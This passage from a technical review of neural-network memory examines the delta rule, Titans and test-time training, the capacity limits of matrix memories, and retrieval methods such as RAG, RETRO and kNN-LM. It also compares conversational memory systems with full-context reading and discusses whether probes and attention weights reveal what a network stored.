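Adding alone can't replace anything. If a story first stores "open" under the key for a door and later stores "closed" under the same key, a read returns the sum of the two. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, first checks what S returns for the key and then writes only the difference:

S ← S + b (v − S k) kᵀ

If the key k has length 1, reading with k after the update returns (1 − b) times the old value plus b times the new one. If b is 1, the new value replaces the old. Schlag and colleagues let the network compute b for each token, as a number between 0 and 1.

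They tested the rule on sequences of 40 key-value pairs that used only 20 keys, so many keys received a new value and the network had to return the latest one. Plain addition failed, and the delta rule learned the task better than the other rules they tried.

The delta rule also helped with ordinary text. On WikiText-103, with a context of 384 words, a standard transformer had a perplexity of 29.6, linear attention with plain addition 33.0, and linear attention with the delta rule 31.5. The gap between the two rules widened when Schlag and colleagues let the memory carry over from one stretch of text to the next without limit. Plain addition then had a perplexity above 260, while the delta rule reached 29.4. Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps vectors from earlier segments, had a perplexity of 65.5 with the same amount of storage, 30.1 with about eight times as much, and 25.5 with 48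 times as much.

### The write of 2014 as a special case

The delta rule and the Neural Turing Machine's erase-then-add write are the same operation when the key selects a single location. Treat each column of S as one location, and let k be one-hot, with a 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. Then S k is column i, and the delta rule changes only that column:

Sᵢ ← Sᵢ + b (v − Sᵢ) = (1 − b) Sᵢ + b v

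With b = 1, column i becomes v. A Neural Turing Machine can make the same replacement by putting all its weight on location i, using an erase vector of ones to clear it and v as the add vector to fill it.

The two differ when the key covers several locations. With full erasure, the Neural Turing Machine changes each location by its own distance from the new value:

Sᵢ ← Sᵢ + wᵢ (v − Sᵢ)

The delta rule first reads the blend r = S k, and then adds the same correction everywhere, scaled by the key:

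Sᵢ ← Sᵢ + b kᵢ (v − r)

Suppose two locations hold one number each, 10 and 0, and the model writes 9 with half its weight on each location. The last column of the table shows the result of reading with a second key, (0.5, −0.5), which is orthogonal to the key used for the write.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Read with (0.5, 0.5) | Read with (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the write | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
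| Neural Turing Machine, full erase | 9.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Delta rule, b = 1 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Delta rule, b = 2 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The delta rule needs b = 2 for an exact write here because this key's squared length is only 0.5. At either strength, it leaves the item stored under the second key intact. The Neural Turing Machine's write, however, pulls the two locations together and halves what the second key returns.

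A Neural Turing Machine could not use the second key, because its weightings have no negative entries. Two such weightings are orthogonal only if no location has a nonzero weight in both, so the machine has to store items in separate rows to keep them from interfering. A matrix memory can spread every item over all its columns and still retrieve each one without interference, as long as their keys are orthogonal.

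Keys with negative entries also let the delta rule rearrange what it has stored. With k = (0.707, −0.707), v = 0 and b = 2, one update swaps the contents of the two columns, as needed to follow cups through a series of swaps. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes delta-rule memories as able to represent more than standard transformers can. But the 2021 network could not make this swap, because its b stays between 0 and 1.

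### A small network trained as it reads

The delta rule is one step of gradient descent, with step size b, on half the squared distance between S k and v. The gradient of this loss is (S k − v)kᵀ. Any small network that maps keys to values can therefore replace the matrix, and the model trains that network on each token as it arrives. Researchers call this test-time training.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, built a family of models at Google Research around such a memory. Let M stand for the memory network, and M(k) for its output when it receives the key k. For each token, the model computes a key and a value and measures the error

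ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient ∇ℓ shows how M's weights would have to change to reduce this error. Behrouz and colleagues call it surprise, because it is large when the memory's output for the key is far from the actual value. The update is

Uₜ = ηₜ Uₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Uₜ

The model computes three numbers from the current token. θ sets how strongly the new surprise changes the memory, η sets how much of the previous update carries over (the momentum), and α sets how much the memory forgets. To read, the model passes a query through M without changing M. Ordinary training sets the other weights, including those that produce the keys, the values and these three numbers. With a single-layer memory, no momentum and no forgetting, the update is the delta rule with b = 2θ.

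Forgetting is cruder here than in a Neural Turing Machine, because α shrinks every weight of the memory at once, while an erase vector clears part of selected rows. If α is 0.01 at each token, 37% of an old weight is left after 100 tokens.

In the formula, momentum repeats the earlier write and does not strengthen the next one, although Behrouz and colleagues justify it by the way people remember what happens just after a surprising event. If η stays at 0.5 and nothing is forgotten, each write eventually has twice its original effect.

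Updating after every token would again make training run one step at a time. The model therefore splits the text into chunks and computes all the gradients in a chunk from the memory at the chunk's start. Each update then ignores the changes made by earlier tokens in the same chunk. For example, if the memory returns 0 for a key that occurs twice in a chunk, first with the value 3 and then with 5, two full delta-rule corrections in sequence would leave 5. Computed from the same starting point, the corrections add 3 and 5, which leaves 8. Smaller steps reduce this error. *TNT* (2025) addresses the conflict between speed and accuracy by training in two stages. The first resets the memory periodically so that computers can process many parts of a text in parallel, and the second fine-tunes the model for more precise use.

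The model combines the memory with ordinary attention over nearby text. In one variant, called memory as a context, the model queries M with each segment of text, places the results in front of the segment, and applies attention to both. A second variant uses a gate to blend the memory's output with that of attention, and a third passes the text through the memory and then through attention.

### What Titans achieved

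Behrouz and colleagues trained models with up to 760 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. At the largest size, an ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 25.2 on Wikipedia text and averaged 48.6% on eight tests of common sense and language. The memory module without attention reached 20.0 and 51.5%, and the gated variant reached 18.6 and 52.5%. The best competing model, which combined a delta-rule memory with attention, reached 19.9 and 51.4%. Behrouz and colleagues claim that all three variants beat it, but the third averaged only 50.9% on the eight tests.

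The lead was much larger in tests of finding a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. A delta-rule network found it 5.4% of the time, the Titans memory alone 80.2%, and memory as a context 97.4%. This comparison did not include a transformer.

The full memory module scored 92.7% on a long-context test. Its accuracy fell to 85.6% without the forgetting mechanism, to 87.1% without momentum, and to 85.3% when a single matrix replaced the small network.

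Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans works on texts of more than 2 million tokens and beats GPT-4 on BABILong, a test that requires combining facts scattered through a long document. They fine-tuned Titans for this test but used GPT-4 without such training, so the result shows that a small model can do well on this task when specialised for it, but not that Titans is better at reading long texts in general.

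### What happened when others tried it

The 2025 Titans paper came without code, as the Neural Turing Machine paper had in 2014. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the memory-as-a-context variant and had to decide several details themselves, such as how many attention layers to use and whether predictions should use every chunk or only the last.

Their results support adding the memory, but not the claim that it beats other designs. A ranking score for film recommendations rose from 0.34 to 0.44 when they added the memory to attention, while an established transformer scored 0.45. Accuracy at predicting missing words in news articles was 5.5% with the memory, 5.2% without it and 5.6% for an ordinary transformer. In forecasting, the memory module slightly outperformed two other networks but did not match the figures in the original paper.

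These models were tiny and read at most 512 tokens, typically in chunks of 32 to 128, so the tests provide little evidence about the long texts that Titans was meant for. In another experiment, Di Nepi and colleagues froze everything except the memory and kept updating it on new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place. They conclude that memory updates alone are not enough for useful learning after training. However, the experiment measured general skill at predicting words, not whether the memory could recall a particular article.

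*On Memory* (2025) tested a Titans memory in world models, which predict how a scene will develop. Over the longest periods, the Titans memory was among the best designs at predicting the model's internal vectors. It did worse than mLSTM, a recurrent network with a matrix memory, at reconstructing the images.

Behrouz and the rest of the Titans team, joined by Razaviyayn, extended the idea in *Nested Learning* (2025). Their model, Hope, has a version of Titans that also adjusts how it computes its keys, values and update strengths during use. This is followed by a chain of feed-forward networks that each update at a different rate. The faster networks adapt quickly but lose what they stored sooner than the slower ones. The team converted the feed-forward networks of two Llama 3 models to work this way and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models then learned new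 categories of text better than the original models, which had the same extra training and were given examples in the context window.

### Does the inner training store anything?

Memories like that of Titans rest on the assumption that a lower error on the stored pairs means a better memory. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, challenged this with two related systems, LaCT and ViTTT. They reversed the inner training, so that each update increased the memory's error, and retrained the whole model from scratch. The LaCT language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Reading with keys instead of queries gave 16.18.

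Liu and colleagues also simplified LaCT one part at a time. Updating only the last layer of the memory network gave the best perplexity, 15.93. Replacing the network with a single matrix and removing momentum did not hurt LaCT, though both changes had hurt Titans. The final simplified version, plain linear attention, scored 16.80. They conclude that these systems mix features rather than store and retrieve pairs.

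That conclusion is probably too broad. Linear attention is itself a sum of stored key-value pairs, so reducing a system to it does not show that the system has no memory. The result of the reversal experiment also depends on the loss. LaCT and ViTTT use the negative dot product of M(k) and v as their loss, so the gradient with respect to the memory's output is −v, whatever the memory holds. Reversing the update therefore flips the sign of each stored value, and the rest of the model can learn to flip it back.

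Titans uses the squared error, and reversing the sign of the update would do more harm there. In a delta-rule memory with b = 1, repeatedly writing 5 under an empty key with the sign reversed would give −5, then −15, then −35. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans but had not tested it because its code was not available. Their evidence is stronger against complicated inner training than against run-time memory itself.

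### Memory tokens and pools of vectors

Other designs keep the run-time memory as a set of separate vectors. The Recurrent Memory Transformer of 2022 reads a long text in segments, along with a few vectors called memory tokens. The model can attend to these like ordinary tokens, and only its updated versions of them carry over to the next segment. Behrouz and colleagues, who developed Titans, report that it outperformed a fine-tuned Recurrent Memory Transformer on BABILong. They attribute this to the older model's small memory of 16 vectors.

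MemoryLLM, from 2024, keeps a much larger, lasting pool of vectors inside the language model and updates the pool with new text. Its successor, M+, adds a trained retriever to find relevant vectors. Xu (2026) reports in *G-MemLLM* that the retriever extends the usable memory to more than 160,000 tokens.

Xu's own system, a course project, attaches 1,024 slots to a frozen language model and updates them with a learned gate:

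new slot = (1 − g) ⊙ old slot + g ⊙ new content

The formula again combines erasing and adding. On a test of factual relations, Llama 3.1-8B's score rose from 55.6 to 63.0. Xu calls this an absolute gain of 13.3%, but it is 7.4 points, and another table in the paper lists the score without memory as 58.5.

### Why exact recall falls as items accumulate

All fixed-size memories eventually have to overwrite or blend. For a matrix memory, the limit depends on d, the number of entries in a key. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d orthogonal directions. Beyond that, reading item i also returns part of other items:

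S kᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ), summed over the other items j

For random keys of d numbers, scaled to length 1, the squared dot product of two keys averages 1/d. With N items stored, the squared length of the interference is therefore about N/d times that of the right answer. With 64-number keys, the interference is as strong as the right answer at about 64 items.

This limit applies to the delta rule too. Suppose a memory with two-number keys holds 10 under (1, 0) and 0 under (0, 1). It must then return 6 for the key (0.6, 0.8), which is a combination of the other two. If the model writes 11 there, the delta rule changes the first two items to 13 and 4. Once the stored keys span the whole space, the stored items determine the output for every other key, so changing that output alters at least one of them.

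Schlag and colleagues observed the limit in an experiment. With 64-number keys and plain addition, errors began to build up at about 60 pairs. Functions that expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers raised the limit accordingly. Ordinary softmax attention did better than all of them, although it was difficult to train with more than 500 pairs.

Zhong and colleagues calculate that, for random keys of 64 numbers, the softmax reduces interference from N/64 to about N/1,200,000, because the exponential makes a good match count far more than many poor ones. But the model has to keep every key and value separately to compute the softmax.

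A deeper memory network like the one in Titans is not limited to d items, but it still has a finite number of weights. A memory of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so no update rule could make it store more than 512 random 128-bit strings. Ordinary text is more predictable than random strings, and a compressed memory can keep the gist of a text long after it has lost the exact names and numbers.

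The tests in *Nested Learning* show the drawback of compression. Models must find items hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens. Unlike the original Titans tests, these include a transformer that can attend to the whole text. The last column gives results for a version of Hope with full attention in place of its Titans component.

| Correct answers, % | Transformer | Titans | Hope | Hope with full attention |
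|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 94.4 |
| One long identifier | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| Several keys | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 60.8 |
| Several queries | 29.8 | 9.4 | 14.2 | 30.6 |
| Several values | 21.5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 24.8 |

Titans finds a single passkey more reliably than the transformer, but it falls far behind when there are several keys. Even at 4,000 tokens, the transformer scores 79.4 with several keys and Titans scores 26.4. Hope improves on Titans in all the harder tests, but only the version with full attention matches the transformer. These results from Behrouz and colleagues are some of the clearest evidence against using a compressed memory alone for exact recall.

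Many designs now combine the two kinds of memory. *DeltaTTT* (2026), which develops a new nonlinear memory, gives all the recurrent models in its comparison exact attention over the latest 512 tokens. Zhoubian and colleagues list other designs that divide items among several matrices, save snapshots of earlier states, or add an entry to an exact cache only when a surprise signal is high enough. Because the surprise signal is computed before later questions arrive, the cache may leave out details needed to answer them. An apartment number mentioned in passing may produce too low a signal to be cached, even though a question about it could come 50,000 tokens later.

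## What does external memory add to the abilities of present models?

A language model can use information that is missing from its weights without any special memory layers. It can read everything in its context window, or a search program can find relevant documents and put them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. An agent, which is a model that works through a long task with tools, can also write notes and reread them later. These documents and notes are external memories in the broad sense, but the model reads them as ordinary text. A memory that stores vectors is worth building only if it works better than these methods, and any external memory is worth using only if it works better than putting everything in the context window.

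### Looking facts up in a library

A model's weights can hold only a limited number of facts, which is one reason to look facts up instead. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes experiments from 2024 in which the number of facts a model could memorise grew in proportion to its size. Repeated training on the same facts helped less each time, and the number memorised levelled off. These results imply that memorising every fact in a public database such as Wikidata during general training is nearly impossible.

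Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps the facts in a searchable collection of text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a network to turn each passage into a vector. A second network turns the question into a vector, and the system fetches the passages with the highest dot products. A language model with 400 million parameters then reads the question together with each passage, and the system combines its predictions:

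p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

Training adjusts the language model and the network that encodes questions, but leaves the passage vectors fixed so they don't become stale. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the system answered 44.5% correctly, compared with 36.6% for an 11-billion-parameter model without lookup. Even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, it was right 11.8% of the time. Current systems usually put all the retrieved passages into one prompt.

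RETRO, introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), builds the lookup into the network. It splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database of up to 1.75 trillion tokens for similar chunks and fetches them along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its original document. An encoder turns the fetched text into vectors, and some of the model's layers attend to them while it predicts the next chunk. RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on a varied collection of text with one twenty-fifth of the parameters. For models of 150 million to 7 billion parameters, the lookup helped about as much as making the model ten times larger. Some of this gain came from copying, because the database contained passages that overlapped with the test text.

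### Does a lookup help a model to reason?

The main results for RETRO and kNN-LM measure how well they predict text. kNN-LM mixes a datastore lookup into a model's predictions. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested whether kNN-LM's better predictions lead to better answers. They added datastores to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One datastore had 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other had 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks.

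The general datastore lowered Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.63 to 9.74. On simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, the lookup mostly made little difference or helped slightly. On reasoning tasks, it usually made the models worse. Llama 2's score on GSM8K fell from 14.8 to 12.1 with the general datastore and to 13.5 with the textbooks.

Geng and colleagues conclude that the lookup hurts reasoning, but most of the losses were small. On six knowledge tests with three models each, the general datastore changed 15 of the 18 scores by less than one point. The finding that the lookup brought no clear gain is better supported than the finding that it hurts reasoning.

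In one of the mistakes, the question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asked how many instruments there were. The lookup found unrelated passages in which the next word was a number, such as 10 or 14. The system answered 10, although the model by itself had correctly answered 11.

Geng and colleagues also tested kNN-LM after adding the test questions and their answers to the datastore, so that the right answer was always among the nearest neighbours. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents. The system still got about half the questions wrong. They interpret this as a limit on how well kNN-LM can reason.

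The limit probably has as much to do with the mixing rule as with memory. Geng and colleagues gave the lookup a share λ of between 0.1 and 0.3 in the final prediction, but the model never read the retrieved passage, which could have changed its own prediction. The perplexities in this test were between 8.2 and 9.4, about what a perfect lookup would produce with λ at 0.1, since the right answer would then have a probability of just over 0.1. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.1 and a wrong word 0.3, mixing in a perfect lookup with λ at 0.1 raises the right word to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 but leaves the wrong word at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the system still gives the wrong answer.

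A model does better when it can read what it retrieves. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a library of 380 billion words from filtered web pages, textbooks, academic papers, mathematics, code and discussion forums. For each question, they put the best 256-word passages into the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column of the table shows the results when a second, exact search reorders the candidates from the first.

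| Score, % | No lookup | Wikipedia, 3 passages | Full library, 3 passages | Full library, 10 passages, second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (hard exam questions) | 39.8 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 53.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 55.9 |
| AGI Eval (school and law entrance exams) | 56.2 | 54.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science), physics | 26.7 | 28.9 | 26.7 | 29.4 |
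| GPQA, biology | 47.4 | 46.2 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 24.6 | 26.8 | 29.0 |

Wikipedia alone helped little, which may explain why earlier researchers had found retrieval useless for such questions. The contrast with kNN-LM is clearest in mathematics. With kNN-LM, a datastore of textbooks lowered scores on GSM8K, whereas reading passages from a collection of mathematical text raised the score on MATH from 46.9 to 52.7. The models, tests and amounts of text also differed, so reading the passages may not account for the whole difference.

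These gains don't show that the model reasons better in general. Lyu and colleagues removed a paragraph only if more than 70% of its word sequences overlapped with a test question, so the library could still contain the same problem in other words, along with its solution. The gains were small and uneven on GPQA, whose questions were written so that searching the web would not give away the answers. A cautious reading is that retrieved text supplies missing facts and worked methods, and that a capable model can apply them. The gains on reasoning puzzles with DeepSeek's Engram table probably came instead from freeing other parts of the network.

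Ju, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowledge Capsules* that stored vectors would work better than text, because retrieved passages have to compete for attention with everything else in the prompt. Their system runs short statements such as "SFTSV infection causes fever" through a frozen model in advance and saves the resulting keys and values. It then inserts the relevant ones at the front of the key-value cache and also puts the original sentences in the prompt. They report better results than ordinary retrieval on several question-answering tests. But the inserted entries compete in the same softmax as the rest of the prompt, and the model would compute nearly the same vectors if it read the statements at the start of the prompt. Any advantage is therefore more likely to come from choosing short, explicit statements than from storing them as vectors.

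### Saved facts or the full conversation

An assistant that talks to the same person for months needs a record of earlier conversations. It can reread the whole record for every question, or save the main points and search them. Zhoubian and colleagues exclude the second kind of system from their survey because it relies on a program outside the model, but this is where text memory competes most directly with a long context window.

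Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, compared the two methods using Mem0, an open-source memory framework. Their version of it works as follows:

1. Split the conversation into short segments, in order.
2. Have a small language model, GPT-5-nano, write down the separate facts in each segment.
3. Turn each fact into a vector and store it with its text in a database.
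4. When a question arrives, fetch the 20 facts whose vectors are most similar to the question's.
5. Give those facts and the question to GPT-5-mini, which writes the answer.

The alternative was to give a model the entire conversation. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each about a conversation history, and the histories averaged 102,000 tokens in this experiment. Conversations averaged 16,000 tokens in LoCoMo and 23,000 in PersonaMem v2, which tests knowledge of a user's habits and preferences.

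| Correct answers, % | Saved facts, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| LoCoMo | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |

The saved facts did much worse on the first two tests because they leave so much out. They took up about one thirty-fifth as much text as the original conversation. Asked how many days had passed between visits to two museums, the system answered 0 instead of 7. The memory had recorded an interest in art-themed day trips but not the dates. In another case, the memory missed that a user who had been going to yoga twice a week later said it was three times.

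GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, which may have favoured the runs in which it wrote them. That bias can't explain the gap between the first two columns, because GPT-5-mini wrote both sets of answers. The third column shows that a full record is only useful to a model that can handle it. GPT-OSS-120B had all the information but did no better on LongMemEval than GPT-5-mini did with its few saved facts.

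A memory that keeps track of changes can come much closer to the score a model gets with the full history. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) presents StateMem and tests it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from 2026. On LongMemEval, the full history scored 66.6%, StateMem 65.6% and Mem0 59.4%. The one-point gap between the first two is about five questions out of 500, too few to rank them after a single run. The model ran with its written reasoning switched off, which may have limited how well it used the full history.

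Much higher scores are now common. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval for its own system with GPT-5.5, and lists two other memory systems at 94.9% and 71.2%. The system scored between 92.2% and 95.6% across eight language models, which the paper takes as evidence that the memory determines the quality of the answers. But *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that scores on such tests increasingly reflect the model's reasoning as context windows grow. The narrow range in *Agent Zero Memory* could also mean that all eight models are strong enough to score near the test's maximum. Giving the same models the full history would help distinguish the two explanations.

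Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* lists Mem0 at 92.5% on LoCoMo, while Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit measured 57.7% with their own setup and a larger set of questions.

Notes also have a weakness that better models can't entirely remove, because the writer has to decide what matters before seeing the question. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) used this weakness to make models forget more like people. In ten short memory tests, nine models with everything in their context windows made almost no mistakes. All nine could repeat 20 digits, while people managed about 7 on average. The researchers then limited each model to four notes, which it could overwrite or delete, and made it answer from the notes alone. The models' scores became much more like people's, most clearly on lists of digits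 and words, where a summary is of little use because every item counts.

### What a question costs

A long history is expensive to reread, although providers now reduce the price. OpenAI and Anthropic charge a tenth of the normal rate for input they have processed recently, because they can reuse its key-value cache. Mem0 pays mainly for writing the facts, and each question after that is cheap. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated the total for one user with a history of 102,000 tokens:

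| Number of questions | Saved facts | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.045 | $0.027 |
| 5 | $0.050 | $0.041 |
| 10 | $0.057 | $0.059 |
| 20 | $0.070 | $0.095 |

The memory of saved facts becomes cheaper than the full history at about ten questions, or about nine when the history is 500,000 tokens long. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as modest, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 82.4% to 49.0%. At those accuracies, the memory has cost 0.71 cents per correct answer after 20 questions, and the full history 0.57 cents. The memory would need about 37 questions to become cheaper per correct answer.

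The calculation applies the discount to every question after the first, but providers don't keep a cache indefinitely, so someone who asks one question a day may pay the full price each time. If every question cost $0.027, the full history would cost more than the saved facts by the second question.

Memory systems can also be both accurate and cheap. In *Agent Zero Memory*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 92.2% of the LongMemEval questions correctly at $0.0018 each. GPT-5.5 scored 3.4 points higher but cost about 20 times as much.

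### How much fits in a window

The case against external memory is strongest when the material fits in the context window. A LoCoMo conversation has fewer than 20,000 tokens, so a current model can read all of it, and a memory system can at best save money. A window of a million tokens could hold about ten LongMemEval histories. Using the full record also avoids having to decide what to save, so it keeps details such as the museum dates and the latest yoga schedule.

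A model may not be able to use all the text that fits in its context window. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit cite several earlier experiments in which models missed information in the middle of long inputs or worked reliably only over much less text than their windows allowed. GPT-OSS-120B's drop from 81.7% on LoCoMo to 48.2% on LongMemEval fits this pattern, though the questions in the two benchmarks also differ.

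Context windows are far too small to replace a library of general knowledge. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 English words, so Lyu and colleagues' library would fill about 500,000 of them, and something has to choose which parts the model reads. Adding a document to a library also avoids the slow and expensive retraining needed to add a fact to the model's weights.

### From recalling a fact to using it

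The best evidence for memory concerns recall, though the result depends on the design. The Memorizing Transformer predicted rare names better when they had appeared earlier in the same document. kNN-LM, which searches a general collection, does less well. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) finds that kNN-LM often fails to make a rare next word more likely, whether the words before it are common or rare. This may be because a rare word has few entries in the datastore, so most of the retrieved neighbours are followed by other words.

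Memory also helps with new definitions that lie outside the window, such as the lemmas that the Memorizing Transformer looked up. Present models hardly need this help when the definition is in the window. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, models read statements such as "Alice lives in New York" and "Alice moved to Boston" and are repeatedly asked who lives where. This task requires the variable binding that motivated external memory in 2014, and the models did it almost perfectly with attention alone.

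Memory gives an assistant access to information from earlier sessions that it would otherwise have lost, but using that information is harder. *MemFail* (2026) describes cases in which the system stored and retrieved the right memory but the model still answered badly. In one, a man called Marek gives a carved wooden coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. When asked about someone who met this condition, the model quoted the rule but hedged instead of saying that Marek would give the coin. *UTILMEM* (2026) also finds a consistent gap between accessing stored evidence and combining it into a useful response.

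The usual tests don't detect this problem. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in LongMemEval is a fact that someone stated in the conversation. A system can therefore score well without inferring anything about how a person thinks or behaves.

MemoryArena is a harder test in which an agent browses websites, makes plans and solves formal problems, and later tasks depend on what it learned from earlier ones. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo reach only 40% to 60% on MemoryArena. Some of that drop must come from the tasks themselves, since browsing and planning are difficult even with perfect memory.

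## Can people read what a network has stored?

An external memory keeps stored information in one place, where researchers can inspect it. They can try to find out which entry the model read, what it contains, and whether it caused the output. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a model can read an entry without using the information in it.

### Where the model looked

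Lookups give the clearest record of how a network uses its memory. Plots of the Neural Turing Machine's head weightings were enough to reveal the algorithm it had learned for copying, and Wu and colleagues found that a Memorizing Transformer looked up lemmas when predicting their names. Engram looks up short phrases in a hashed table, and the text alone determines the row numbers, so anyone with the code can calculate them.

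A weighting shows how strongly a model read each entry, but an entry's effect also depends on its value. Suppose an attention layer puts a weight of 0.9 on the value 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 on the value 5. The first entry adds 0.09 to the result and the second adds 0.5. If two entries have the same value, weight can move from one to the other without changing the result.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the outputs of recurrent networks with an attention layer, on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, words with high weights should also matter most by other measures, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed, and different weights should give different outputs. The weights correlated only weakly with the other measures, and for many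 examples they found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each example after training, and so had not shown that a trained network would produce such weights. They also found that on some of the tasks, equal weights for every word did about as well as learned ones, which makes those tasks a poor test of attention. When they gave a simpler network fixed attention weights, it did better with the original network's weights than with alternatives trained to give the same predictions.

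The two papers partly disagree about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to give the only account of a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that several accounts could be plausible. The weights are also hard to interpret in practice, including in transformers, because by the time a layer attends to a word's vector, earlier layers have mixed in information from other words. A high weight on "bank" may therefore reflect information from "river". The weights reliably show which entries a layer read, but they are weak evidence of why the model gave its answer.

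### Decoding a map and a plan

In 2016, Graves and colleagues trained probes to find out what the differentiable neural computer (DNC) had written to its memory. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recover a known fact from a network's internal vectors. Their probes used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the totals into probabilities.

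The researchers first decoded the map of the London Underground. Each connection was a triple of three-digit numbers for two stations and a line, so they built a probe from nine classifiers, one for each digit. They trained it on 40,000 vectors the network had written to memory, each paired with the triple the network was receiving when it wrote the vector. They then applied the probe to single memory locations and recovered the connections stored there.

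In one example, the question started at Victoria and named the line to take at each of seven steps. At the last step, the probe decoded the read head's search key as Oxford Circus and the eastbound Central line, with no destination. It decoded the contents of the location the head retrieved as the complete triple, including the correct destination, Tottenham Court Road. The decoded contents were therefore consistent with the record of where the network looked. But the paper gives no accuracy figure for this probe, and its plots leave out labels not involved in the example, which makes the decoding look cleaner.

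The second study used the block puzzle, in which the network stores several goals and only later learns which one to carry out. Graves and colleagues analysed 800 episodes as follows:

1. When the network learned its goal, they noted every location that a read head gave a weight of more than 0.01.
2. They took the contents of those locations from the time when the network had last written to them.
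3. They averaged these contents into one vector.
4. They trained a probe to predict the network's first five moves from that vector, using 80% of the episodes for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

The probe predicted the first move with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for predictions based on how often the network made each move at that point. The network had written some of these vectors up to about 60 steps before it moved a block. Graves and colleagues concluded that the network had made a plan and stored its decision in memory.

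### What a probe proves

The 89% comes from episodes that the probe had not trained on, so the averaged vectors contain information about the first move in a form that a simple weighted sum can extract. This does not show that the network had already chosen the move. The best first move depends on the goal and the starting board, both of which the network had received by the time it finished writing the goal. It might have stored only those, and the probe might have learned to work out the move from them.

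Action frequencies are a weak baseline here because they use neither the goal nor the board. A stronger baseline would be the same kind of probe trained on a plain description of the goal and the board. If that probe did much worse than 89%, the network must have done some of the planning before it wrote to memory.

The result also doesn't show that the network used what it had stored. A DNC calculates its output by adding two parts:

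output = (result from the controller) + W × (vectors just read from memory)

Here W is a learned matrix. The controller in the block puzzle was an LSTM, so it could keep a plan in its own state and follow it even if a copy in memory had no effect. Taguchi and Tsuruoka's copying machines did something similar when they produced parts of a sequence without reading the rows that held it. The feedforward controller in Graves and colleagues' copying tests could not do this because it had no state of its own.

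A researcher could test whether the stored plan affected the network's choice of move. They would replace the contents of the relevant memory locations with those from an episode that had the same board but a different first move, then check whether the network made that other move.

Probes also find only what someone has thought to label. The map probe could recover stations because the researchers knew which triple the network was receiving at each step. If a location also held a running count that nobody suspected, the probe would not reveal it. Even when a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

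### Feed-forward layers read as memories

An ordinary transformer has no separate table of knowledge, but its feed-forward layers have a similar form. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote such a layer as

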